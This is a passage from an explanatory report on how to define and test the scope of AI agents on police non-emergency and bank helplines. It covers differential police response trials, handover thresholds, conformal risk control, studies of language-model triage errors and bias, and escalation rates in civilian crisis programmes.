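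The departments divided non-emergency calls between the old and new responses for four to six months, and excluded emergencies from the test. Callers who got a new response could still insist on a patrol car, though they rarely did.

The plan was for every call taker to switch between old and new responses at random, so that differences between them could not affect the comparison. Garden Grove came closest, with software that alternated calls between the two responses. Toledo made one call taker's position experimental. Greensboro split its call takers into two groups, and the control group dispatched calls in the old way for four days in a row. In Toledo and Greensboro, a careful or careless group could have influenced the results. McEwen and colleagues found the groups comparable and describe the project as a quasi-experiment.

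In Greensboro, 10.4% of calls on control days went to something other than a patrol car, mostly the telephone unit. On experimental days, 19.5% did. Differences between call takers alone seem unlikely to explain the increase. Larceny reports made up the largest group, but the telephone unit also took more than thirty types of call that it did not take on control days. Another 26.9% of calls on experimental days were eligible for a delayed visit. McEwen and colleagues add the two figures and report that 46.4% of calls could have received an alternative response.

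The 46.4% figure does not measure the share of calls that an AI agent could keep. An officer would still have gone to more than half of those calls, only later. The rest, 19.5% of all calls, did not need a patrol car, but people handled them throughout. In Greensboro, a call taker screened each telephone report, and an officer then called the person back within an hour, which gave the department another chance to notice if something was wrong.

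The departments did save time. Without the alternatives, Toledo's patrol officers would have handled about 6,325 more calls during the test. Four people in its telephone unit did work that would have taken at least ten officers. But travel time to emergencies did not fall significantly. So a department that expects an agent on its non-emergency line to speed up emergency response should measure whether it does.

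The evaluators surveyed more than 11,930 callers over the whole project. Satisfaction during the test was high for every main response:

| Response | Satisfied, average of the three cities | "Very satisfied", Greensboro |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol car | 95.4% | 69.8% |
| Delayed patrol car | 94.4% | 57.1% |
| Report by telephone | 94.2% | 60.4% |

The averages are almost identical, but callers in Greensboro liked the alternatives less. Satisfaction also depended on whether the call taker had warned the caller of a possible delay. Before the test, only 29.2% of callers surveyed in Toledo said they would have accepted at least one alternative, such as a telephone report or an appointment. People may therefore be too pessimistic about services they haven't tried, which could include AI agents.

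Worden (1993), in *Toward Equity and Efficiency in Law Enforcement*, studied differential response in Lansing, Michigan, and concluded that a police department could gain efficiency without treating callers inequitably. An AI agent needs its own fairness check, because callers who speak little English or have trouble hearing may find it harder to supply the facts that the scope requires.

### What the test did not measure well

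None of these results shows how many callers came to harm because someone misclassified their call. Lewin and Acevedo's list of questions for the evaluation covers response times, officers' workload, arrests, costs and satisfaction, but not harm to callers. The executive summary by McEwen and colleagues gives no figure for such harm either.

Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect rare, serious harm. If one caller in 1,000 had been seriously harmed after a telephone report and had still answered the survey, satisfaction would have fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point. The difference in satisfaction between callers who were sent a patrol car and those who reported by telephone was more than ten times as large, and even that was too small to cause alarm.

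The error rates from the recordings show only whether call takers followed the procedure. Reviewers know what the caller said but not what else was happening, so they could find no error in a call where the call taker asked every question correctly but took a telephone report from someone whose attacker was standing beside them.

Lewin and Acevedo did plan to count the calls that changed category once an officer arrived, which comes closer. But that count can't reveal mistakes among calls that ended with a telephone report, because no officer went. The four-month trial offered a way to find those mistakes, since the departments were still dispatching calls as before. They could have looked up what the officer found on every call marked for a telephone report. The executive summary reports no such comparison, though it would have been the project's most valuable number for anyone setting an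 agent's scope.

### What narrow rules cost

Programmes that send unarmed civilians to some 911 calls have had to write similar rules. Denver's STAR programme sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to certain types of call, such as welfare checks and trespassing, if there is no sign of weapons, violence or a serious medical need. New York's B-HEARD programme covers one broad type, mental health emergencies, but excludes calls that involve a weapon or an imminent risk of harm. Both programmes select calls by type and by the facts of the particular call, as Greensboro did. Their rules can be somewhat looser than an AI agent's because a team at the scene can ask for police backup.

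Strict rules can exclude many of the cases a programme was meant to handle, as happened in New York. The City Comptroller's audit of B-HEARD (2025) found that over 60% of the mental health calls in the programme's areas and hours were ineligible. Some were potentially dangerous, and for others staff had not gathered enough information to decide. Ineligible callers generally got police officers and an ambulance, the response the programme was meant to replace.

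More than a third of the eligible calls did not get a B-HEARD team either. Looser rules would not have helped those callers, and might have made things worse by increasing demand for the same teams. If too few cases reach an agent, the deployer should check whether the rules are the cause before widening its scope.

For every fact that an AI agent's scope requires, some callers won't know the answer, and their calls will go to a person. A deployer can record which requirement or exclusion caused each transfer. If one of them excludes hundreds of calls a month and hardly any prove serious, it may be too strict. The excluded callers wait for a person in a queue that may also include someone with an emergency, so too much caution is also risky.

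The agent that New Orleans has been testing on its 911 line takes only duplicate reports of a crash, and only when call takers are busy. A crash on a busy road can bring in dozens of calls from passing drivers. If the agent mishandles the twentieth call, help is probably already on its way because of the first.

The condition about busy call takers matters because a person can answer at once during a quiet hour, whereas during a rush the phone may keep ringing, and an agent that is somewhat worse than a person may still be better than no answer. But the twentieth caller may be reporting a different crash half a mile away, or may have just seen smoke coming from the first one. The agent should therefore have to establish that the location matches and that the caller has nothing new to add.

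### A scope for a police non-emergency line

The table below applies these ideas to an imaginary police department. Some exclusions hold for every row, so the department writes them once. The agent hands the call to a person if:

- anyone needs or wants medical help, however long ago the incident happened;
- anyone is afraid or in danger, or a suspect is nearby;
- the caller is a child, or is too upset or confused to answer;
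- the caller asks for a person;
- the caller cannot supply one of the required facts.

| Case type | Required facts | Further exclusions | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about permits, opening hours or copies of reports | What the caller wants to know; that it does not concern something happening now | The caller describes an incident or is worried about someone | Answer from approved text, send a link, end the call |
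| Theft of a bicycle, parcel or similar item | Place and item; that the theft happened over an hour ago | Someone entered a home; the thief took a weapon or medicine; the caller knows the thief; there is evidence to collect | Write the report, give a reference number, end the call |
| Damage to a parked car | Place; that the damage happened over an hour ago; that nobody was in the car | The caller suspects a particular person; it has happened before; the car blocks traffic | Write the report and leave it open for staff to review |
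| Loud music | Address; that nobody is hurt, fighting or calling for help | Screaming, threats or a weapon; the caller has argued with the neighbours; police have recorded violence at the address | Put the complaint in the dispatcher's queue |
| Crash that someone has already reported, when call takers are busy | Location and direction of travel, matching the first report | The caller was in the crash or has anything new to report | Say that the centre knows about the crash, add the call to the record, end the call |
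| Anything else | None | None | Transfer to a person |

The agent may take only the actions in the last column. For instance, it cannot close a noise complaint or tell the caller that no officer will come. It also cannot promise that an officer will come, partly because a broken promise can expose the department to a negligence claim.

Suppose a caller reports that a bicycle disappeared from the garage overnight. The case type fits and the theft is several hours old, but the garage is part of the house, so the agent passes the call to a person. A scope that permitted all "theft" would have let the agent keep the call. The exclusions for car damage serve a similar purpose. A scratched door could be a routine insurance matter, but it is more serious if the caller says that a former partner did it and that this is the third time this month.

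The agent may do less under the loud-music row than under the theft row because the situation is still developing. Once a thief has gone, a delay of a few hours seldom makes the victim less safe. But a party can turn into a fight after the call ends, and if the complaint is in the dispatcher's queue, a person can at least still see it.

Each row needs its own estimate of residual risk, based on old calls that would have met all its conditions. The rate of serious cases among all noise complaints overstates the risk if the exclusions work, and the department can't assume that they do. But each added condition leaves fewer old calls to check, and the department may need thousands per row to show that serious cases are very rare. A department with limited records is therefore better off starting with two or three common case types than with a scheme as detailed as Greensboro's.

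### A shorter scope for a bank helpline

A bank can use the same columns but has to define a serious case differently. Here, a case is serious if a customer could lose money that the bank may not recover, or if someone else is controlling what the customer does. In every row, the agent hands over the call if the caller fails the identity check, mentions a payment they did not make, or seems to be following someone's instructions.

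| Case type | Required facts | Further exclusions | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a fee | Which fee, and when the bank charged it | The customer cannot afford food or rent | Explain the fee; refund it up to a fixed amount |
| Lost card | Which card; when the customer last had it | Someone took it by force or trickery | Freeze the card; send a new one to the address on file |
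| Change of address | Old and new address | The customer has just reported a lost card or changed their telephone number | Record the request for a member of staff to approve |
| Payment to someone new | None | Every case | Transfer to a person |

Replacing a card and changing an address are both routine, but together they would let a thief have a new card sent to their own house. The bank therefore has to check combinations of requests, including those made in separate calls, as well as single requests.

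Freezing a card should be an exception to the general exclusions. If a customer mentions a payment they did not make, the agent should freeze the card before transferring the call, because the thief may spend more while the customer waits. A mistaken freeze could leave the customer unable to pay for petrol, but staff can undo it in minutes.

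## Deciding at intake whether the agent keeps the case

Someone calls the imaginary police department about loud music, gives the address, and says that nobody is hurt, fighting or calling for help. The complaint meets every condition in the loud-music row of the scope, so the agent may take it. But the caller hesitated before answering, and the agent's software estimates a 0.4% chance that the call is serious. The department has to decide in advance how high that estimate may go before the agent passes the call to a dispatcher.

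### The handover threshold

The answer depends on what two mistakes cost. Handing over a routine call costs c, which covers a few minutes of a dispatcher's time and a longer wait for the next caller. Keeping a serious call costs H, the harm from a missing or late response. If p is the probability that the call is serious, the expected costs are:

- p × H for keeping the call;
- (1 − p) × c for handing it over, since the handover is unnecessary only if the call is routine.

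Handing over is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

p > c ÷ (c + H)

If missing a serious call is 1,000 times as bad as handing over a routine one, the agent should hand over any call with more than a 1 ÷ 1,001 chance of being serious, or about 0.1%. The loud-music call has a 0.4% chance, so it goes to a dispatcher. An agent that kept every call that was "probably routine" would be using a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if missing an assault is no worse than interrupting a dispatcher unnecessarily.

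Dispatchers miss some of the serious calls they receive, and the formula doesn't account for this. If they miss a share m, handing over a serious call saves only (1 − m) × H, and the threshold becomes c ÷ (c + (1 − m) × H). Call takers in the Western Cape miss 46% of serious cases, and at that rate the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The choice of H affects the threshold more, because reasonable people could pick values that differ by a factor of ten.

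### An example with 1,000 calls

Suppose 10 of 1,000 calls are serious, and a detector catches 90% of the serious calls and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It catches 9 serious calls, misses 1 and raises 99 false alarms. The agent hands over the 108 flagged calls and keeps the other 892. One of the 892 is serious, so the residual risk is about 0.11%.

Dispatchers would get 108 calls instead of 1,000, but 0.11% of the calls the agent kept would be serious, slightly above the 0.1% threshold. With H at 1,000c, the loss would be 99c from false alarms and 1,000c from the missed call, or 1,099c in total. Passing every call to a dispatcher would lose 990c, so by its own valuation the department would be slightly better off without the agent.

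The result changes a good deal with the share of calls that are serious and the share of those that the detector catches:

| Serious calls per 1,000 | Share caught | Missed | False alarms | Kept | Residual risk | Cost with the detector | Cost of handing over every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 99 | 892 | 0.11% | 1,099c | 990c |
| 10 | 80% | 2 | 99 | 893 | 0.22% | 2,099c | 990c |
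| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 99 | 891 | 0.01% | 199c | 990c |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 100 | 899 | 0.01% | 200c | 999c |
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 95 | 860 | 0.58% | 5,095c | 950c |

(Missing 0.1 calls per 1,000 means missing one in every 10,000.)

Cutting the share of serious calls from 1% to 0.1% reduces the residual risk about as much as raising the detector's catch rate from 90% to 99%. A department can often cut the share by narrowing the scope, while a detector that catches 99% may not exist. But a narrower scope also removes the serious calls that are easiest to detect, such as those in which the caller mentions screaming. The detector will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining serious calls, so the department should measure the detector's catch rate on calls that meet the scope's conditions.

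A false-alarm rate of 10% may also be optimistic. Geneva's human dispatchers caught 87.5% of serious cases, but Larribau and colleagues found that the dispatchers also sent an ambulance with lights and sirens to more than half of the routine ones.

### Who should decide what a missed case costs

If a handover takes four minutes, setting H at 1,000c treats one missed serious call as equal to 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, of a dispatcher's time. That may be reasonable for a theft report that should have gone to a detective. It looks far too low for an assault that ends in a death, since few police chiefs would say in public that preventing such a death is worth less than two weeks of a dispatcher's work. With H at 10,000c, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the residual risk in the first row of the table is eleven times the threshold.

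Call records can't supply H, because it is a judgement about harm. The company that sells the agent shouldn't set it, since a low H lets the agent keep more calls and makes the product look more useful. The call centre's manager has a similar conflict of interest, because the centre gains the saved hours while callers bear the harm. It would be better to leave the choice to people who answer publicly for missed emergencies, such as the police chief and the city council, with advice from call takers and a doctor. Staff can ask them how many needless transfers they would accept to catch one more assault. The answer is H ÷ c. They should give it before they learn how many calls the agent would keep, or the hoped-for savings may influence it.

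A handover also has a bigger downside when callers are queuing, so a department could justify a somewhat higher threshold at busy times, provided it sets both thresholds in advance.

### Letting the agent decline a case

*Selective prediction* means using a model that may decline to answer, which here means handing the call to a person. The model's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, coverage is 89.2% and the error rate is 0.11%.

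A department can score its old calls, sort them from safest to riskiest, and calculate the residual risk if the agent had kept only the safest 10%, 20% and so on. If the scores are useful, the risk will be lowest when the agent keeps only the safest calls and rise as it keeps more. If the risk is about the same at every level, the scores aren't separating serious calls from routine ones, and declining more calls won't save anyone work or make the kept ones safer.

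The scores also have to match actual rates, so about four in 1,000 of the calls that score 0.4% should prove serious. A language model will state a percentage if asked, but *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that this stated confidence depends on the wording of the prompt. It is safer to check the scores against recorded outcomes than to assume they are accurate.

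Selective prediction works best on calls that are visibly ambiguous. It helps little when a caller heard screaming but mentions only the music, because that call looks like any other noise complaint and gets a low score.

### Setting the threshold from old cases

*Conformal risk control* is a way of choosing the threshold so that the expected error stays under a limit. It uses held-out cases, meaning old cases with known outcomes that nobody used to build the model. Suppose the department wants no more than one call in 1,000 to be both serious and kept. It would then:

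1. Score n held-out calls with the agent's software.
2. Start with a threshold so low that the agent hands over every call, and raise it gradually, counting the serious calls that the agent would have kept. Call this number k.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is still within the limit.

With 4,999 old calls and a limit of 0.1%, k can be at most 4. Adding one to k treats the next call as a miss, in case the old calls were unusually easy. With fewer than 999 old calls, even k = 0 breaks the limit, so the agent isn't allowed to keep any calls.

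The method works with either a good or a poor model, though a poor one will hand over more calls. The guarantee holds on average over the samples of old calls that the department might have drawn, and it covers only the error that the department chose to limit. For example, if ten in every 1,000 calls are serious, the agent could miss one of those ten and still meet the limit of 0.1% of all calls.

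To limit the miss rate instead, the department would follow the same steps using only serious calls. With 99 of them and a limit of 10%, k can be at most 9. If one call in 100 is serious, the department would have to check about 9,900 calls to find those 99.

### When the incoming calls change

Both methods rely on new calls being like the old ones. Suppose a storm overloads 911, people try the non-emergency number instead, and the share of serious calls rises from 1% to 5%. The detector still catches 90% of serious calls, but the residual risk rises from 0.11% to 0.58%, so a threshold that met the department's limit in the old records no longer does.

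New kinds of danger are harder to screen for. During a power cut, a complaint about a neighbour's noisy generator could be the first sign of carbon monoxide poisoning, if the neighbour is running it indoors. If past noise complaints don't include generators, the model may give this one a low risk score, and the agent will keep the case. A narrow list of permitted cases, such as one that allows only loud music complaints, protects the neighbour better because the agent would decline a complaint about a generator.

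Putting an agent on the line can change who calls and what they say. Advertising the number attracts new callers, and people learn which words get them through to a person. A software update can change the scores even if the callers stay the same. Statisticians can reweight old cases to match a new mix of cases if they know how the mix has changed, but a department will often find that out only afterwards. The department should at least repeat the calibration after every update and suspend the threshold during a disaster, when a person should take any call that describes an incident.

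### Alerts that dispatchers did not act on

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial in Copenhagen from September 2018 to the end of 2019, described in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The trial remains one of the best-designed tests of AI on live emergency calls, although its model predates the language models in today's agents. The model listened to calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it.

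Across 169,049 calls, 1,110 of them about confirmed cardiac arrests, the model caught 85.0% of the arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But 82% of the model's alarms were false, compared with 44% of the dispatchers'.

Showing dispatchers the alerts made little difference. They recognised 93.1% of 318 cardiac arrests when they saw the alerts and 90.5% of 336 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Dispatchers often ignored the alerts, perhaps because most were wrong.

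If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 ambulances per extra arrest. By the threshold formula, acting on every alert is worthwhile if missing a cardiac arrest is more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance run. Most people would probably say it is. An AI agent that transfers calls automatically would not depend on a dispatcher heeding an alert, but the dispatcher who receives the call could still dismiss it after many false alarms.

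### Clear emergencies and developing ones

Current language models seem to recognise obvious emergencies well. In January 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The service had to choose one of four answers, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that the service chose the emergency department in all 128 trials involving stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta.

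It did much worse on two emergencies that were still developing, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). It chose a less urgent answer in 33 of 64 trials (52%), and 28 of these involved asthma. In several answers, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to assign one of five priority levels to written 911 calls. For all six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, every model called for officers immediately. The models were less consistent on nine calls where the danger was uncertain, including one from a person who had overheard screaming and seen bruises on a neighbour the next day. A non-emergency line gets few calls about violence in progress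 and many uncertain ones, so good results on obvious emergencies are only mildly reassuring about the cases an agent would keep.

The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often AI misses emergencies, though. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases to six other models in several formats:

| How the patient's message was worded | How the model answered | Under-triaged |
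|---|---|---|
| Original test wording | One letter, with an explanation and a confidence score | 17% |
| Ordinary patient's language | In prose | 50% |
| Ordinary patient's language | One letter only | 21% |

Many of the prose answers told the patient to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms got worse. The scoring classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as a miss. A doctor who reviewed 23 prose answers from across the experiment rated 20 safe.

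The reply acknowledges that it tested the underlying models of several companies, not ChatGPT Health, and couldn't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how that advice was scored. Both studies base their emergency figures on only two illnesses. A deployer shouldn't use 52% or 17% as its own miss rate, but it should test an agent in the format callers will use and score what happens to the caller.

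A telephone agent may give conditional advice, such as "Go to the emergency department if your blood sugar is high." This can be sensible if the conversation continues, but if the agent then ends the call, nobody finds out whether the blood sugar was high. The agent should get the reading or hand over the call.

Somewhat newer models also miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, of 50 high-risk breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The best model, ChatGPT-5.5, avoided under-triage in 92% of cases, which is close to the detector's rate in the 1,000-call example. But with only 50 cases, ChatGPT-5.5's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

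Research on real patients is rarer. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with doctors' triage of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models chose the same urgency level as the doctor for 61.7% of patients. When they disagreed, the doctor may sometimes have been wrong. The doctors had also met the patients, whereas the models had only their records. Even so, the result suggests that performance on tidy written cases may not carry over to real ones.

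### What the caller leaves out

A model may do well when given all the facts but badly when it has to find them. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.2 on 566 written telephone-triage cases. When they asked it directly what each patient should do, it answered correctly for 47%, and most of its errors were too cautious. They then built a system in which the model answered the questions in a nurses' guideline, ordered from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" determined the outcome. This raised accuracy to 95%. On 50 of the cases, the system scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%.

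This supports making an agent follow a written protocol instead of asking a model for its overall impression. But the organisation that wrote the guidelines also wrote the cases, and designed each one to test a particular guideline question. On two sets of cases from other sources, the system's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that many of those cases didn't include enough detail to reach a decision without asking the patient for more.

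The system could not ask questions, and it treated anything the notes did not mention as absent. On the loud-music call, the same rule would lead an agent to conclude that there is no screaming because the caller has not mentioned any. An agent needs to be able to record an answer as unknown, then ask about it or hand over the call. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that does this.

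Callers can also steer a model towards the wrong answer. In a test of ChatGPT Health, researchers added an "anchoring" statement, a remark that could bias the model's judgement, to some borderline cases. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 trials with such a statement and in 8 of 240 without one. A call to a non-emergency number may have a similar effect, because the choice of number implies that the matter is minor. The agent's instructions should therefore not describe callers' problems as routine.

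Even the suicide warning was unreliable in that test. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis message in all 16 trials. When the researchers added medical measurements such as laboratory results to the same case, it showed the message in none of 16 trials. A fixed rule triggered by any mention of a suicide method should have worked in all 32.

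### Callers for whom errors are more likely

A voice agent usually has to turn speech into text, and speech recognition works better for some callers than for others. *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a triage system for Caribbean emergency calls, cites a test in which five commercial systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for White speakers. A large version of the speech model Whisper made 89 errors per 100 words on Jamaican Patois. A smaller version made 30 after training on recordings of Patois, still enough to lose many important words.

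Accented speech does not always cause this much trouble. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five systems on speakers with six first languages, and the best made only about five or six errors per 100 words. However, the speakers were making recordings for research, and frightened callers on a noisy street may be harder to transcribe. A deployer also cannot assume that newer software has solved the problem. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites an evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 that found the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

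An average catch rate can hide poor detection for some callers. Suppose the detector catches 95% of serious calls from people the agent transcribes well and 62% from people it transcribes badly. If the badly transcribed group makes 15% of the serious calls, the overall catch rate is still 90%. If one call in 100 is serious and the false-alarm rate is 10% in both groups, the residual risk is 0.06% for the well-transcribed callers and 0.42% for the others. Conformal risk control would not reveal this difference unless the department calibrated the threshold separately for each group.

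Even a perfect transcript would not remove unequal treatment. In Guey and colleagues' experiment, pairs of calls differed only in a detail about someone's religious appearance, sex or race. The detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 of a level for calls about violence in progress and 0.207 of a level for the uncertain calls. All 34 changes of half a level or more came from the uncertain calls.

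Some of the changes went against the expected stereotype. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, describing him as Black lowered the average priority in English. The effects also varied by language. Gender made about twice as much difference in Mandarin as in English, and the reverse was true for race. Testing an agent only in English, or only for the bias its developers expect, could therefore miss a lot of bias.

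A deployer can send a call to a person whenever the speech software's confidence score for its transcript is low. Callers with certain accents will then be transferred more often and may wait longer, which is also unequal. But waiting longer to reach a person is usually less harmful than having an agent mishear a call for help, and a department can shorten the wait by adding staff who speak the callers' languages.

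### Why one model's mistakes repeat

In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) found that some human call takers were much more likely than others to give the same type of call a high priority. The study covered 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a dispatch centre in southeast Michigan, where chance largely determined who answered each call. An earlier conference version of the paper put the gap between the two ends of the range at 30 percentage points.

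This is unfair to callers who reach the wrong person, but it also limits how many calls any one person's mistake can affect. Suppose that 1,000 callers a year say that a neighbour who was screaming has "gone quiet now". If each call has an independent 2% chance of reaching someone who takes this as good news, about 20 calls will go wrong in a typical year, and rarely more than 30. If one agent answers every call instead, and there is a 2% chance that it consistently misreads the phrase, the expected number of errors is still 20, but there is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance of 1,000.

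Repeated tests show that language models make such consistent errors. Janiszewski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 ten times on 50 cases, asking it to assign one of five broad levels of urgency without giving it the guideline. It was wrong on the same 12 cases in all ten runs. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) found that a model given Japanese descriptions of symptoms kept under-triaging urgent cases even when its answers were made more consistent. A caller who rings back may therefore get the same wrong answer from the agent, whereas a second call taker might have noticed the danger.

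Adding more copies of the model as checkers helps less than the number of copies suggests. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, so a second model from another company is a useful but not independent check.

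Theoretical work also supports variety more generally. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is the most accurate choice for each of them alone. Their work concerns settings such as employers screening applicants, so it applies only loosely to a call centre. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rejects some objections to shared algorithms but accepts that a variety of them gives better information, provided that the shared one is no better than the rest. If an agent is clearly more accurate than most call takers, its accuracy may outweigh the loss of variety. Its errors are also easier to reproduce, and once staff find one, they can correct it for every later caller at once.

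### Where AI does better than people

The Copenhagen model is the clearest example of AI outperforming people on live calls. It detected more cardiac arrests than trained nurses and paramedics did, and in the group that saw its alerts, the alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. The guideline-following system's lead over nurses is weaker evidence because it was about two cases in 50, and all 50 were written around the system's own guidelines.

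An agent can also ask every required question on every call, even at the end of a night shift, when a human call taker may be tired. Most of the call takers' errors in Garden Grove came from not asking enough, and a deployer can stop an agent from filing a report until it has an answer to every required question.

These strengths are most useful when the AI gives a serious case another chance of reaching help. For example, a department could run a detector on calls people already handle and have a second dispatcher review the ones it flags. If the detector misses a call, the first dispatcher may still catch it. But if an agent keeps the calls that score low, a person may never look at them, so the same detector needs to be much more accurate before a department can rely on it.

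## Noticing that an accepted case has turned serious

Suppose the agent keeps the loud-music complaint because nothing at intake suggested danger, and then a fight breaks out next door while the caller is still giving details. The agent needs a way to notice. How much effort a deployer should put into building one depends partly on how often accepted cases turn serious.

An *escalation rate* is the share of accepted cases that somebody escalates. Some of the clearest counts come from community responder programmes, which send unarmed civilians to low-risk 911 calls. Their escalation rate is the share of calls on which a team asks for police. A team may ask for police because the situation changed or because the call taker misjudged it from the start. The counts don't separate the two, but in both cases somebody had to notice the problem after the call was under way.

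### How often responders ask for police

In Eugene, Oregon, a clinic ran a crisis programme called CAHOOTS. The Eugene Police Department's *CAHOOTS Program Analysis* (2021) found that teams needed police backup on 311 calls in 2019. It counted a call only if dispatchers sent CAHOOTS alone, the team reached the scene, and officers arrived after the team did.

Other organisations have published different rates for CAHOOTS, mostly because they divided by different numbers. The Vera Institute of Justice compared the 311 calls with an estimated 24,000 responses, which gives 1.3%. CSG Justice Center's *Eugene, OR* puts the rate at "less than 1 percent", but also cites 311 requests in 17,700 calls, which is 1.8%. Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Crisis Assistance Helping Out on the Streets (CAHOOTS)* gives a lower count, 250 requests in almost 24,000 calls. The police department's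 figure is 2% of the calls that began with CAHOOTS alone. That denominator is the most useful for a deployer, because a team can't escalate to the police if officers are already there.

*STAR Program Evaluation* (Blick, Cervantes and colleagues, 2021) found that none of the 748 incidents in the six-month pilot of Denver's STAR programme led to a request for police help. But officers already at the scene had asked for STAR in 260 of them, leaving 488 others. By the rule of three used earlier, zero requests in 488 incidents is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

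*Strengthening Alternative 911 Emergency Response*, from the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab, reports that as of March 2025 the HEART programme in Durham, North Carolina, had called for police on 0.02% of "calls for service" and for an ambulance on 0.36%. The lab, which helped the city set up HEART, doesn't say which calls these percentages are based on. HEART would have asked for police about five times if they cover all of the nearly 25,000 calls reported in Tradeoffs' *How Durham North Carolina Got Police Onboard With Unarmed Crisis Response* (2025), or two or three times if they cover only the 12,000 or so calls that unarmed teams took.

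| Programme | Requests for police | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAHOOTS, 2019 | 311 | About 24,000 responses, by an outside estimate | 1.3% |
| CAHOOTS, 2019 | 311 | 17,700 calls to which dispatchers sent CAHOOTS, alone or with others | 1.8% |
| CAHOOTS, 2019 | 311 | About 14,200 calls that CAHOOTS started alone and reached | 2.2% |
| STAR, June to November 2020 | 0 | 748 incidents | 0% |
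| STAR, June to November 2020 | 0 | 488 incidents to which officers had not called the team | 0% |
| HEART, to March 2025 | Perhaps 2 to 5 | "Calls for service" | 0.02% |

The rate in Eugene also varied widely by type of call. Teams asked for police on about 1% of calls to assist the public, 4% of welfare checks and 5% of calls about a suicidal person. On criminal trespass calls where the team arrived and found the person, they asked for police on 23 of 69, or 33%. A department that added trespass to a low-risk scope because the overall rate was 2% would underestimate how often its teams would ask for police.

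Most requests were not emergencies. The police analysts searched the notes of the 311 calls for a lights-and-sirens code and found it in 25, which is about one in 570 of the calls that CAHOOTS started alone. The search would have missed any emergency that nobody recorded with that code.

### Careful selection and missing records

These rates are low partly because the programmes avoid risky calls. Denver's STAR van worked on weekdays from 10 am to 6 pm in selected areas. It took only seven types of call, and excluded those involving weapons or violence. Only 2.8% of the police department's incidents were eligible, including calls that the van couldn't reach. According to CSG Justice Center's *Durham, NC* (2024), Durham's unarmed teams go only to calls where the caller reports no weapon or threat of violence, and a police officer goes with a clinician to other calls.

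If police are sent to a call from the start, it isn't counted as a backup call, however badly it goes. In Eugene, CAHOOTS and the police both attended 2,018 calls in 2019, and only 311 of these counted as backup. Some call takers also send police when the rules don't require it. One told researchers that she always sent police along with the civilian team to calls about suicide or public intoxication, according to the Center for American Progress's *Dispatching Community Responders to 911 Calls*.

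Boulder's CARE team, another alternative to police, was similarly cautious, and few of its calls escalated beyond what it could handle. The City of Boulder's *2024-2025 Statistical Report* attributes the team's low use to that caution. A low escalation rate is therefore good evidence that a programme chose its calls well, but poor evidence that it could safely take more.

A rate near zero may also mean that escalations are unrecorded or recorded under another name. Durham's 0.02% probably leaves some out. *Leveraging Data to Strengthen Alternative Response Programs* (Solis Torres, Doyle and Sorrells, 2025) lists the programme's measures, in which backup means police help that responders need for their own safety, and "referred to police" is a separate outcome. If a team finds that a trespasser has stolen something and leaves the matter to an officer, the call has escalated in the ordinary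 sense but may not appear in the backup rate.

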